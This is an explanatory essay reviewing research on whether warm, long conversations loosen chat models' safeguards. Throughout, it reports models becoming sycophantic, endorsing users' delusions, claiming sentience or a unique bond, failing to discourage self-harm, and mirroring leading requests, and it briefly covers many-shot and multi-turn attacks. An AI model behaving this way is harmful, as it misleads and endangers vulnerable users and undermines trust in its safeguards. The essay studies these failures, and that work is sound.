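# Does emotional rapport in a long chat teach a language model a looser policy?

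## What would it mean for rapport to teach a model a looser policy?

A chat model is a large language model, a program that continues text, which its developer has trained to write one side of a conversation. The training also sets limits on the model's answers. ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors normally point a person in crisis towards human help, disagree with a user who has the facts wrong, and decline to explain how to hurt someone. In some long conversations, they stop keeping to these limits. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes this pattern in ChatGPT, which may correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first speaks of intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

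OpenAI attributed this to length, writing that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. But conversations of this kind are often warm as well as long, with the user confiding in the model, the model offering comfort and the user thanking it, over fifty messages or so. Rapport here means the warmth, trust, disclosure and mutual support that accumulate in the text, whether or not anything lies behind them. A model's policy is its tendency to give one kind of reply rather than another in a given situation. The hypothesis is that rapport shifts the policy much as worked examples in a prompt do, because the model infers from the supportive exchanges that it should be more permissive.

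### What the model has to work with

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, but chatting does not. Anthropic's course page *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* divides the information available to the model into what training put in the weights and what is in the current context. The context is the text the model receives as input when it writes a reply. It consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), followed by every turn so far, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it.

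For each new reply, the model works from that whole transcript again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, calls the interface "stateless", which means the application sends the full history every time. A test feature now lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a few minutes, which saves sending it again. The guide adds that a developer can write the earlier assistant messages instead of using Claude's own replies. So a researcher can give a model twenty turns of invented friendship and see how it responds, and the model has no other record to check them against.

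The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, is large enough that an emotional conversation seldom fills it. Anthropic lists a maximum of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its models. When a chat approaches the limit, the application can replace the history with a summary. Memory features also work through text. The model writes a note in one conversation, and the application inserts it at the start of the next. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of such memory systems, found that they may increase sycophancy, which is agreement, praise or validation beyond what the facts support.

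Within one conversation, rapport can affect the model only through the text in its context, so a fresh copy of the model given the same transcript would be in the same position as the copy that took part in the conversation.

### Where the limits come from

A model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Developers then train it to be an assistant, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies written by people or other models. In preference optimisation, developers show it pairs of replies and train it to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model's tendency to refuse some requests comes largely from these later stages. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues,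 2026) describes the result as a character, the Assistant, to which training ties the model only loosely.

Training can also loosen a policy without rapport. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. A model with this fault may flatter a user in its first reply. An over-agreeable answer at the end of a long, warm chat is therefore weak evidence that rapport loosened the policy, unless we know how the same model answers the same question at the start.

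In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from text in the conversation, while the weights stay the same. For example, a model shown three English words with their French equivalents, then a fourth English word, supplies the French. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot, and many-shot prompting supplies dozens or hundreds of them. It can change the character a model expresses as well as teach it vocabulary. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) filled the context with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement, each with the answer a psychopath or a narcissist might give. The behaviour of the model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, all within 128 examples. They explain this curve by treating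 the examples as evidence for a latent concept, a hidden hypothesis such as "this speaker is a narcissist".

The same paper covers activation steering, a second way to change behaviour without retraining. As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers can find a direction $d$ by averaging the activations for texts that have some property and subtracting the average for texts that lack it. While the model writes, they replace an activation $v$ with $v + m \cdot d$, where $m$ sets the strength. If rapport works through some internal representation of warmth, steering is a way to produce that representation without the conversation.

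### Four ways to be looser

"Looser" covers at least four different failures, and a model can show one without the others.

The most obvious way a policy can loosen is that the model starts answering harmful requests. For example, it might refuse to tell a user how to get into a former partner's phone in the first turn, then explain the method in the thirtieth. OpenAI's hotline example is another case.

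Over-agreement, or sycophancy, can occur even when the subject is permitted. In one example from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a user describes one side of a quarrel and the model declares that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over roughly 38,000 conversations in which people sought advice about their own lives, and found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against the model and 9% when the user did not. Warmth alone doesn't easily explain this difference, since pushback is a form of friction. But the difference is only a correlation, and a user who pushes back may also be fond of the model.

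Whether a belief is false is a question of fact, not of taste or loyalty. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. A model that agrees reinforces a false and dangerous belief. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode repeats one user's account of talking to the model for an hour, after which it "began insisting that I am a divine messenger from God". The hour suggests a gradual change, but this was the faulty GPT-4o, and we can't tell from a one-line anecdote what the model would have said in the first minute.

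In the last failure, which concerns the relationship itself, the model presents itself as the user's only support. For example, when a lonely user mentions skipping dinner with friends, the model replies that it is always there and understands the user in a way the friends never could. OpenAI calls the corresponding condition in the user "emotional reliance", which it defines, according to Search Engine Journal, as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a paper on mental-health dialogues, argues that models usually cross such boundaries gradually, moving over many comforting replies into over-assurance or something like a clinician's authority.

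A study that combines these into one "safety" score can obscure which of them changed. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request but still tell the user to rely on no one but the model.

### A hypothesis that could be false

Put loosely, "rapport makes models permissive" is hard to refute, because almost any late failure in a friendly chat would seem to confirm it. A sharper version compares two histories. Let $W_n$ be a conversation of $n$ warm turns and $N_n$ a conversation of $n$ neutral turns, equally long and containing the same facts about the user. Both end with the same request, $q$. The hypothesis predicts

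$$P(\text{looser reply} \mid W_n, q) > P(\text{looser reply} \mid N_n, q),$$

with a gap that widens, at least for a while, as $n$ grows. The first part says that warmth matters. The second is what makes "learning" an apt word, since evidence accumulates. If the two probabilities are equal, the hypothesis is wrong. If one kind sentence just before the request has the whole effect and nineteen more add nothing, warmth matters but the comparison with many-shot prompting fails. And the answer may differ across the four outcomes, so each needs its own test.

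One reason to doubt the hypothesis is that a supportive chat usually contains no harmful requests followed by compliant answers, which are the demonstrations a many-shot attack relies on. In a supportive chat, someone might say they slept badly and the model responds kindly. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, call a harmless request with a helpful answer a benign compliance demonstration, and they ask whether such examples make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, less likely, or have no effect. For rapport to teach a looser policy, the model has to generalise from "this assistant is kind and helpful" to "this assistant is lenient". It might not, because kindness could just as easily be evidence that the assistant is careful.

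### Twenty warm turns and a request

In an invented case, Ruth has been on a prescribed antidepressant for eight months. One evening she tells a chat model about her sleep, a quarrel with her sister, and how flat the tablets make her feel. Over twenty turns the model responds sympathetically, helps her draft a message to her sister, and praises her honesty. When she writes that it understands her better than her doctor does, it thanks her for her trust. Then she writes that she is stopping the tablets tonight and asks it to tell her she is doing the right thing. It replies that it is proud of her, whereas in a new chat it would have urged her to speak to the prescriber first, because stopping suddenly can be harmful.

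The BBC's Gerken reported a similar case in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. A Reddit user said they had told ChatGPT about their decision to stop taking medication, and it answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". The model was again the faulty GPT-4o, so bad training may be the whole explanation. But in Ruth's case the model behaves well in a new chat, so something in the transcript must account for the difference, and there are six candidates.

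**(A) Demonstrations of compliance.** Ruth asked for sympathy, a draft and reassurance, and the model gave her all three. On this account, those turns act as worked examples of granting requests, so the model grants the last request too. The tenderness is incidental, and twenty brisk, obliging answers about spreadsheets should loosen the policy about as much.

**(B) An inferred persona or relationship.** The transcript reads like a conversation between confidants, who tend to take each other's side in the human writing the model learned from. The model would then follow a looser policy because its earlier replies imply that kind of speaker. Lu and colleagues found that simulated therapy-like conversations moved three models away from their default Assistant character, while coding conversations largely did not, which is consistent with this explanation.

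Learning from compliance (A) and inferring a relationship (B) are both in-context learning, in which the weights stay fixed and earlier text serves as evidence. They differ in what the model infers from that text. In A it infers "requests get granted here", and in B it infers "I am her friend". The two can overlap somewhat, since Bigelow and colleagues used demonstrations to induce personas. Still, they predict different behavior from a model that has acted as an affectionate friend for twenty turns while refusing requests.

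**(C) The latest message.** "Tell me I'm doing the right thing" is a leading request, and the model might give the same reply without any history. Lu and colleagues found that the user's most recent message strongly predicted how Assistant-like the next reply would be. They also note that the message itself depends on the conversation. Ruth, for example, is unlikely to have written that sentence in her first turn.

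**(D) Length and attention dilution.** The system prompt might tell the model never to encourage anyone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. On this account, that instruction has less influence on the reply after twenty turns because the model is also attending to all the other text. Twenty turns about tomato plants would weaken it as much as twenty turns of rapport. This explanation is the closest to OpenAI's own.

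**(E) An internal state of warmth.** *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identifies directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts, and shows that they influence behaviour, including the rate of sycophancy. Anthropic's summary of the same title (2026) gives the example of a "loving" direction that becomes active before and during a reply to someone sad. On this view, the looser policy depends on how active such a representation is when the model begins to answer Ruth. This need not involve a mood that has built up all evening, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state of that kind. They found only representations tied to the text at hand, although the model can draw on earlier ones. A state of warmth may therefore be the means by which an inferred relationship or an emotional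 last message affects the reply, rather than a competing explanation.

**(F) Legitimate information about the user.** If Ruth had mentioned in the eighth turn that her doctor had agreed to end the treatment and that tonight was the last step of a planned reduction, encouraging her would be reasonable, and a model that ignored that turn would give a worse answer. Context can also call for more caution. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to notice when earlier signs of distress change the meaning of an ordinary-looking request, and reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. But a transcript also shows what a user would like to hear. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real context from 38 people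 and found that models echoed a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately. Ruth's wish to stop has no bearing on whether stopping tonight is safe.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same reply. The warm history may lead Ruth to phrase her question as a plea to a friend, that phrasing may cause most of the shift, and the system prompt may by then have too little influence to prevent it. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic gave newer models real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic, and noted that such a history makes it harder for Claude to change direction because it tries to stay consistent. Learning from earlier compliance would produce that inertia, and so would inferring a friendship. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one part of the conversation, holding the others constant, and measuring how much of the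 shift remains.

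## Do models loosen their limits in long supportive conversations?

Ruth's conversation is invented, so before choosing among the six explanations we need evidence that real models change in this way. There is a fair amount, though it differs a lot between the four outcomes. Most of it comes from studies that varied how much history a model had, and very few of those varied its warmth.

### Agreement with the user

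Jain and Park tested for over-agreement by directly comparing models with a conversation history to the same models without one. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a study website running GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had a single continuous conversation, which by the end averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, with and without these histories. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and each ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" Another model, GPT-4o, marked a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. On a sample of 300 replies, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

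The researchers supplied the history either as the student's actual conversation or as a memory profile, a set of notes about the student that a model had extracted from that conversation. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without any history, then the change in percentage points with each form.

| Model | No history | Actual conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
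| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Four of the five models became more agreeable with at least one form of history. (The Llama figure leaves out 38% of the conversations because the model produced gibberish when they were in its context.) But the conversations were not especially warm, since the students asked about coursework, statistics, cooking and travel, and only occasionally about their feelings.

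In a further condition with no real user, the researchers filled the context with unrelated question-and-answer exchanges generated by ChatGPT, matched in length to each student's conversation. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, the rise was about as large as with the real conversation. A relationship with the student can't explain these increases, since the student's conversation wasn't in the context. The cause could be the length of the text or the many obliging answers in it, and this design can't separate the two.

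The memory profiles are harder to reconcile with the comparison to many-shot prompting. A profile describes the user and contains few or no replies for the model to imitate, yet in three models it raised sycophancy far more than the full conversation did. Demonstrations of compliance (explanation A) therefore cannot explain that increase. A profile supplies information about the user (F), and a model might infer a relationship from it (B). The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and Park suggest that such instructions may influence sycophancy more than the user's history does.

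*Recalling Too Well* reports the same pattern for commercial memory products. The researchers generated short conversations, at most four turns a side, in which a user states a misconception. They then asked a question on the subject and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, the rate was 5.7% when the model was given the conversation itself and 41.2% when it was given notes from Mem0, one of these products. The notes averaged 47 tokens, a sentence or two, so length can't explain the difference either.

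Mem0 mostly records what the user said. When the researchers made it record the assistant's replies as well, the rate fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. They attribute the drop to corrections in those replies, which the usual notes leave out. Earlier replies can evidently make a model more or less agreeable, depending on their content.

The same researchers also varied how the assistant had behaved in the earlier conversation, which is closer to the question of rapport. When the model was given the plain conversation without a memory product, sycophancy on the moral questions was 6.1% after an ordinarily helpful assistant, 5.3% after a critical one and 15.5% after a supportive one. On science and medicine, a supportive assistant raised it only from 1.5% to 2.8%. So a supportive history can make a model more agreeable within a few turns. But the supportive assistant had gone along with the same misconception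 that the final question was about, so the model may have been sticking to a position it had already taken. A test of warmth alone would need an assistant that was kind throughout and said nothing about the disputed point.

### False beliefs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who believe a chatbot harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages, most of them from conversations with GPT-4o. A model labelled the messages using 28 codes, and on a sample its labels matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. In 37.5%, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, as when one called an idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

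After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation ran more than 50% longer than it did after other messages at the same relative position. After either side declared romantic interest, it ran more than twice as long. The researchers suggest that these topics might promote long conversations or result from them, and that safeguards "may degrade in multi-turn settings".

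We can't tell from logs like these whether a claim of sentience keeps a person talking, or whether a person who is already absorbed both talks longer and draws such claims out. To find out, we would need to know what the same model would have written in reply to the same message after a shorter or less warm conversation, and nobody ran that conversation. The researchers also chose these people because something had gone wrong, so we can't use the logs to estimate how often a long supportive chat ends this way.

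*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, supplies part of the missing comparison. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 harmed users. At each user message, they gave a newer model the real transcript up to that point and had it write the next reply. They scored the reply and then discarded it, so each test used the original history. With GPT-5.4, they also varied the length of the history by adding up to 400 of the messages immediately before the stretch.

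A deeper history might worsen the replies just because it contains more bad behaviour to copy. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation

$$y = \alpha + \beta_d \frac{N}{100} + \beta_p \frac{p}{0.1} + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the reply shows a given behaviour and 0 if it does not, $N$ is the number of added messages, $p$ is the share of earlier assistant messages that show the same behaviour, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_d$ is then the effect of 100 more messages when the share of earlier examples stays the same. For delusional behaviour, it was about 4 percentage points.

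This is evidence of loosening, since the same user message drew a worse reply when more history preceded it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the added messages bring length, affection and more of the delusion all at once. Even when the share of assistant messages that endorse a delusion is held constant, their number grows with the conversation. If the share is one in five, ten assistant messages contain two examples and a hundred contain twenty. Many-shot prompting also increases the number of examples, so part of $\beta_d$ could still reflect learning from demonstrations.

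The "delusional" category covers four behaviours, from endorsing a delusion to talking about awakening and consciousness. Without the added messages, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of its replies and used such metaphysical themes in 41.1%. A rise of a few points in the whole category could therefore come mostly from metaphysical language. Other models endorsed delusions far more often without the added messages, including Grok 4.20, which did so in 62.3% of its replies.

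Models also differ in how they respond to a conversation as it gets longer. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns of a simulated conversation about the belief that reality is a computer simulation. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk and the lowest safety.

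In a stricter design, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The invented user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some of them about AI. Four raters judged how far each reply recognised a possible clinical problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised one by the third day and Claude Opus 4.5 by the fifth, and both largely continued to do so. GPT-5.1 Instant took a week, while GPT-4o and several older Claude models took three weeks or more. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 never recognised one. Over the month, these four engaged less with the content of the delusions and offered more emotional support, although the raters agreed poorly on how to score support.

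A long history does not loosen every model's limits, and some models became firmer. But the user's messages grow more alarming each day, so a model that reacted only to the latest message would also appear to become firmer. Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might have gone differently.

Instructions to a model can reduce its endorsement of unsupported beliefs. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations with nine invented users. Each user had three conversations: one with periodic grounding (interventions meant to keep the model to what is supported), one with a safety persona set once, and one with neither. Judge models scored all 27 conversations from −1 to 4 for endorsing unsupported beliefs. Grounding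 lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The researchers detected no difference between grounding and the persona.

The researchers removed the intervention prompts, system messages and reasoning before scoring to hide the condition from the judges. A test classifier still identified the condition from the remaining assistant text 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, so the judges may have picked up the same cues. A bigger limitation for the question of rapport is that each score covers a whole conversation. A model that endorsed the user's belief in its first reply could score the same as one that endorsed it only after ten turns.

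### The limits of the relationship

In *DelusionEval*, conversation length had its largest effect on relational behaviour. With the share of earlier examples held constant, 100 more messages made GPT-5.4 about 6 points more likely to profess friendship or romantic interest, or to claim a unique connection with the user. This fits the drift that Lu and colleagues found in therapy-like chats.

Different models can reply differently to the same conversation history. In one transcript, a user reminds the chatbot of an old promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 replied that this "may be the most important thing anyone has said to me". Given the same transcript, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it has no feelings in the human sense. Across the whole test, Mini showed less relational behaviour than GPT-5.4 (7.1% against 11.1%), but GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three, showed no less than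 GPT-5.4.

The user's most recent messages also seem to matter in the chat logs. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. This looks more like a response to what the user just said (explanation C) than an effect that built up slowly. But the user may have taken weeks to express that interest, and the chatbot's earlier warmth may have encouraged it.

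A model can also fail at this boundary without having loosened its limits. In the 30-day experiment by Sterna and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Instant had reached a stable clinical view of the invented user by day 21, but it never advised him to step back from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on 28 of the 30 days. GPT-5.1 Instant offered comfort and stayed available throughout.

### Harmful requests

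OpenAI published its hotline example on 26 August 2025, when it faced a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports the lawsuit's claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did. That count presumably includes any referrals to help, so it doesn't show when the safeguards failed. OpenAI's statement is better evidence that safeguards can fail, since a company has little reason to invent such a fault. But the statement gives no failure rate and doesn't mention warmth.

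Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* gives further results for the training OpenAI described in May 2026, which teaches ChatGPT to notice earlier signs of distress. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in tests about harm to others and by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm. Gains of that size suggest that the previous system had plenty of room to improve, but they don't show that rapport caused its failures, because a model can also miss earlier warning signs with a user it has no rapport with. Anthropic's 2026 figures on personal guidance also cover long, emotional exchanges, but they measure sycophancy.

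In *DelusionEval*'s replayed logs, GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated violence or self-harm (0.7% and 0.0% of replies), and extra history had no clear effect on this. But when users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages of history. Although this omission may badly let down someone in danger, it is a different failure from giving instructions.

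Older models did worse. In the original logs, Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm after 56.4% of them and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9%. Users also sent 82 messages about violence towards others, and the chatbot discouraged violence after only 16.7% of them. Again, we can't tell from the logs whether the chatbot would have responded better in a new chat.

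Strong emotion can weaken a model's limits even without rapport. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, built simulated users from 298 dialogues, most of them ethically fraught. The users' emotions depended on the fraction $t/T$, where $t$ is the current turn and $T$ is the total number of turns. They moved from mild confusion to blame, then to a direct challenge to the chatbot, and finally to weary defiance. The chatbots generally stayed safe and polite, but as the emotion escalated, they more often set weaker boundaries or fell back on rigid moralising. In some failures, they showed empathy at the expense of responsibility.

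That last failure sounds like Ruth's case, but these users become hostile, whereas Ruth became fond. They mostly want the chatbot to excuse them and rarely ask for help doing harm. The schedule also makes later messages angrier, so the rise in failures can't be attributed to the accumulated history. One furious message after twelve calm turns might produce the same reply.

People who attack a model over many turns can sometimes get answers that it would refuse at the start. But they design the conversation to get those answers, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary friendliness.

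Over-agreement has the broadest support of the four outcomes, because several models gave more sycophantic advice on identical dilemmas once they had some history or a profile of the user. The evidence for false beliefs and relational boundaries is still good but narrower, because it comes mainly from one model's replies to real transcripts, and other models moved in different directions. The evidence is thinnest for plainly harmful requests after ordinary rapport. None of these experiments compared how a model responds to a request such as how to get into a former partner's phone after twenty turns of warm chat about the user's day and after an equally long neutral chat.

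## How much of the change comes from length alone?

OpenAI attributes the hotline failures to length rather than rapport. The most specific version of this explanation is attention dilution (explanation D), which depends on how a model divides its attention among the tokens in its context.

### What a long conversation can dilute

A model combines information from different parts of its context through attention. When it processes a token, each of its many attention heads gives every token so far a score, $s_j$, and converts the scores into weights:

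$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{s_k}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. The head then averages the information at those tokens, using the weights $a_j$. The weights sum to one, so any weight that goes to new text comes from older text.

If an attention head puts the same weight on every token, a 200-token system prompt gets 10% of the attention in a 2,000-token context. At 40,000 tokens, slightly longer than the average two-week conversation in Jain and Park's study, it gets 0.5%. For the prompt to keep its 10% share at that length, each of its tokens would need about 22 times the weight of every other token.

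Some tokens do get that much extra weight, because the scores depend on what the text says and where it is. *FocuSFT* (2026), a paper on training models for long contexts, describes a U-shaped bias towards the beginning and end of the context, regardless of what the text there says. The first few tokens also act as "attention sinks", where attention heads put their weight when nothing else is relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives the example of a 160-token context whose first position receives about half the attention, or about 80 times an even share. Since a sink carries little information, adding up the attention on a system prompt can overstate the prompt's influence.

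*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measures this more directly. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by identical text, then compared the activations $t$ tokens later, so any remaining difference had to come from the prompt. Under uniform attention, the prompt's share shrinks as $1/t$. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank more slowly, roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, ten times as much text cuts the prompt's influence by a factor of 3.5 to 5. When Xiang boosted the attention scores of an instruction, models followed it better but also tended to echo it in their answers.

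Dilution weakens the effect of text in the context, such as an instruction in the system prompt, because attention is spread over more text as the conversation grows. Many of a model's limits, such as a habit of caution, are learned in training and stored in the weights, so they don't depend on a reminder in the context. If dilution is at work, a long conversation should therefore weaken special instructions and leave the model closer to its trained default.

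But even a trained habit depends on the model noticing that a request is dangerous, and the evidence for that may be a single remark from much earlier in the conversation. Dilution could weaken that remark's influence too.

### Fading instructions and the effect of reminders

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that models follow their instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. In the study, two copies of a model talked to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" for one and an instruction to be very happy for the other. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a program to score how well the answer followed the system prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both now old, drifted significantly from their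 instructions within eight rounds.

The researchers also tracked attention to the system prompt in a smaller Llama model. Attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but fell sharply from one turn to the next, whereas uniform attention would have produced a smooth decline regardless of turns. They note that attention and obedience fell together, but that this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

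In the same conversations, the model also gradually adopted the instructions given to its partner. For instance, a partner told to be happy could make the model more cheerful. Length alone can't explain this, because the direction of the change depends on what the partner wrote. This effect is closer to what the rapport hypothesis predicts, although becoming more cheerful is not the same as adopting a looser policy.

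Reminders can test for dilution, because repeating an instruction near the end of the context should restore its influence. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which four current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had largely stopped showing symptoms by the end.

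Repeating the full description of the student slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. The most effective method slowed it by 87%, using another model to identify which behaviours had faded and write an instruction about them. No method eliminated the decline. The researchers found no evidence that intervening only after drift appeared worked better overall than reminding the model on a fixed schedule.

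On the fixed schedule, repeating the full description just before a reply stopped the decline but recovered little of what had been lost. The score rose by an average of only 0.8 points over intervals with a repetition, after falling by about 5 points over intervals without one. If dilution were the whole cause, the repetition should have brought the student's behaviour back to where it started. The scores may understate the effect, because the repeated description was in the context for only one of the two replies that judges rated each time. Still, the result suggests that the intervening conversation influences the model in a way that repeating the original instruction doesn't fully override.

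### Padding and harmful requests

Length may affect a model's refusals differently from how it affects its portrayal of a student with ADHD. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how length affects refusals in AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools. They gave four models harmful tasks and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material.

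With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its original rate according to the results section. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding and more often as the context neared the model's maximum length. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

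Length therefore has no consistent effect on refusals, at least in these models. Refusal rates at the longest lengths are also hard to interpret because some of the models were no longer working properly. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them had halved. A model that can't follow a request may decline it for reasons unrelated to safety, and the researchers suspect this explains some of the extra refusals.

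Performance on harmful tasks also deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. This comparison measured how much of the task the agent completed and did not measure refusals separately. Padding before the task is more relevant to a chat, where the history comes before the latest request. Ruth's twenty turns would also come to only a few thousand tokens.

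An earlier benchmark, *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), found a more uniform decline. It tested 16 models on 1,543 risky instructions, each accompanied by material averaging 5,424 words. GPT-4o responded safely to 73.7% of the instructions on their own and 40.4% with the long material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 94.0% to 76.8%.

This test varied more than length, because the annotators had chosen material related to the harm being tested. The scoring was also stricter for long contexts, where a model had to respond safely both when the instruction came before the material and when it came after. The stricter scoring can't account for the whole drop, because if GPT-4o had remained safe 73.7% of the time in each position, it would have been safe in both at least 47% of the time. But the subject of the material could account for the rest.

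In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of diluting unsafe text with harmless text. They studied 15 safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe, so their results may not carry over to chat models. In one test, they surrounded an unsafe passage with harmless Wikipedia text. As the total grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of unsafe passages that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. In a second test, they reached the same length by repeating the unsafe passage, with no harmless text, and the share caught fell only from 85% to 68%.

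Most of the drop in detection evidently came from the harmless text. The researchers examined attention in six of the classifiers and found that the unsafe passage received a third to a fifth as much in the longest contexts as in the shortest. Letting these classifiers see only the unsafe passage raised detection from about 48% to 70%.

If chat models behave similarly, length could help explain Ruth's case without weakening any instruction. Her last message mentions "the tablets", but the detail that they are a prescribed antidepressant appears much earlier, among remarks about her sleep and her sister. The model might congratulate her because it gives too little weight to that detail, which is what makes stopping dangerous. Neutral conversation would have this effect as much as affectionate conversation would. This explanation works less well for someone who keeps returning to thoughts of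 suicide, because the evidence of danger grows with the conversation.

### The pull back to the default

The clearest evidence about very long conversations suggests that models don't generally loosen their policies. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests for things like recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions to see how the model would respond.

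At the start, models playing a character answered unsafe questions more often than the same models without one. As the conversation grew, their refusal rate rose toward that of the plain model. For example, when asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma 3 27B initially answered as Lestat with advice about where to strike. After 102 rounds, it refused outright. The characters' knowledge and style also faded, and the researchers suggest that the accumulating dialogue dilutes the character description in the system prompt.

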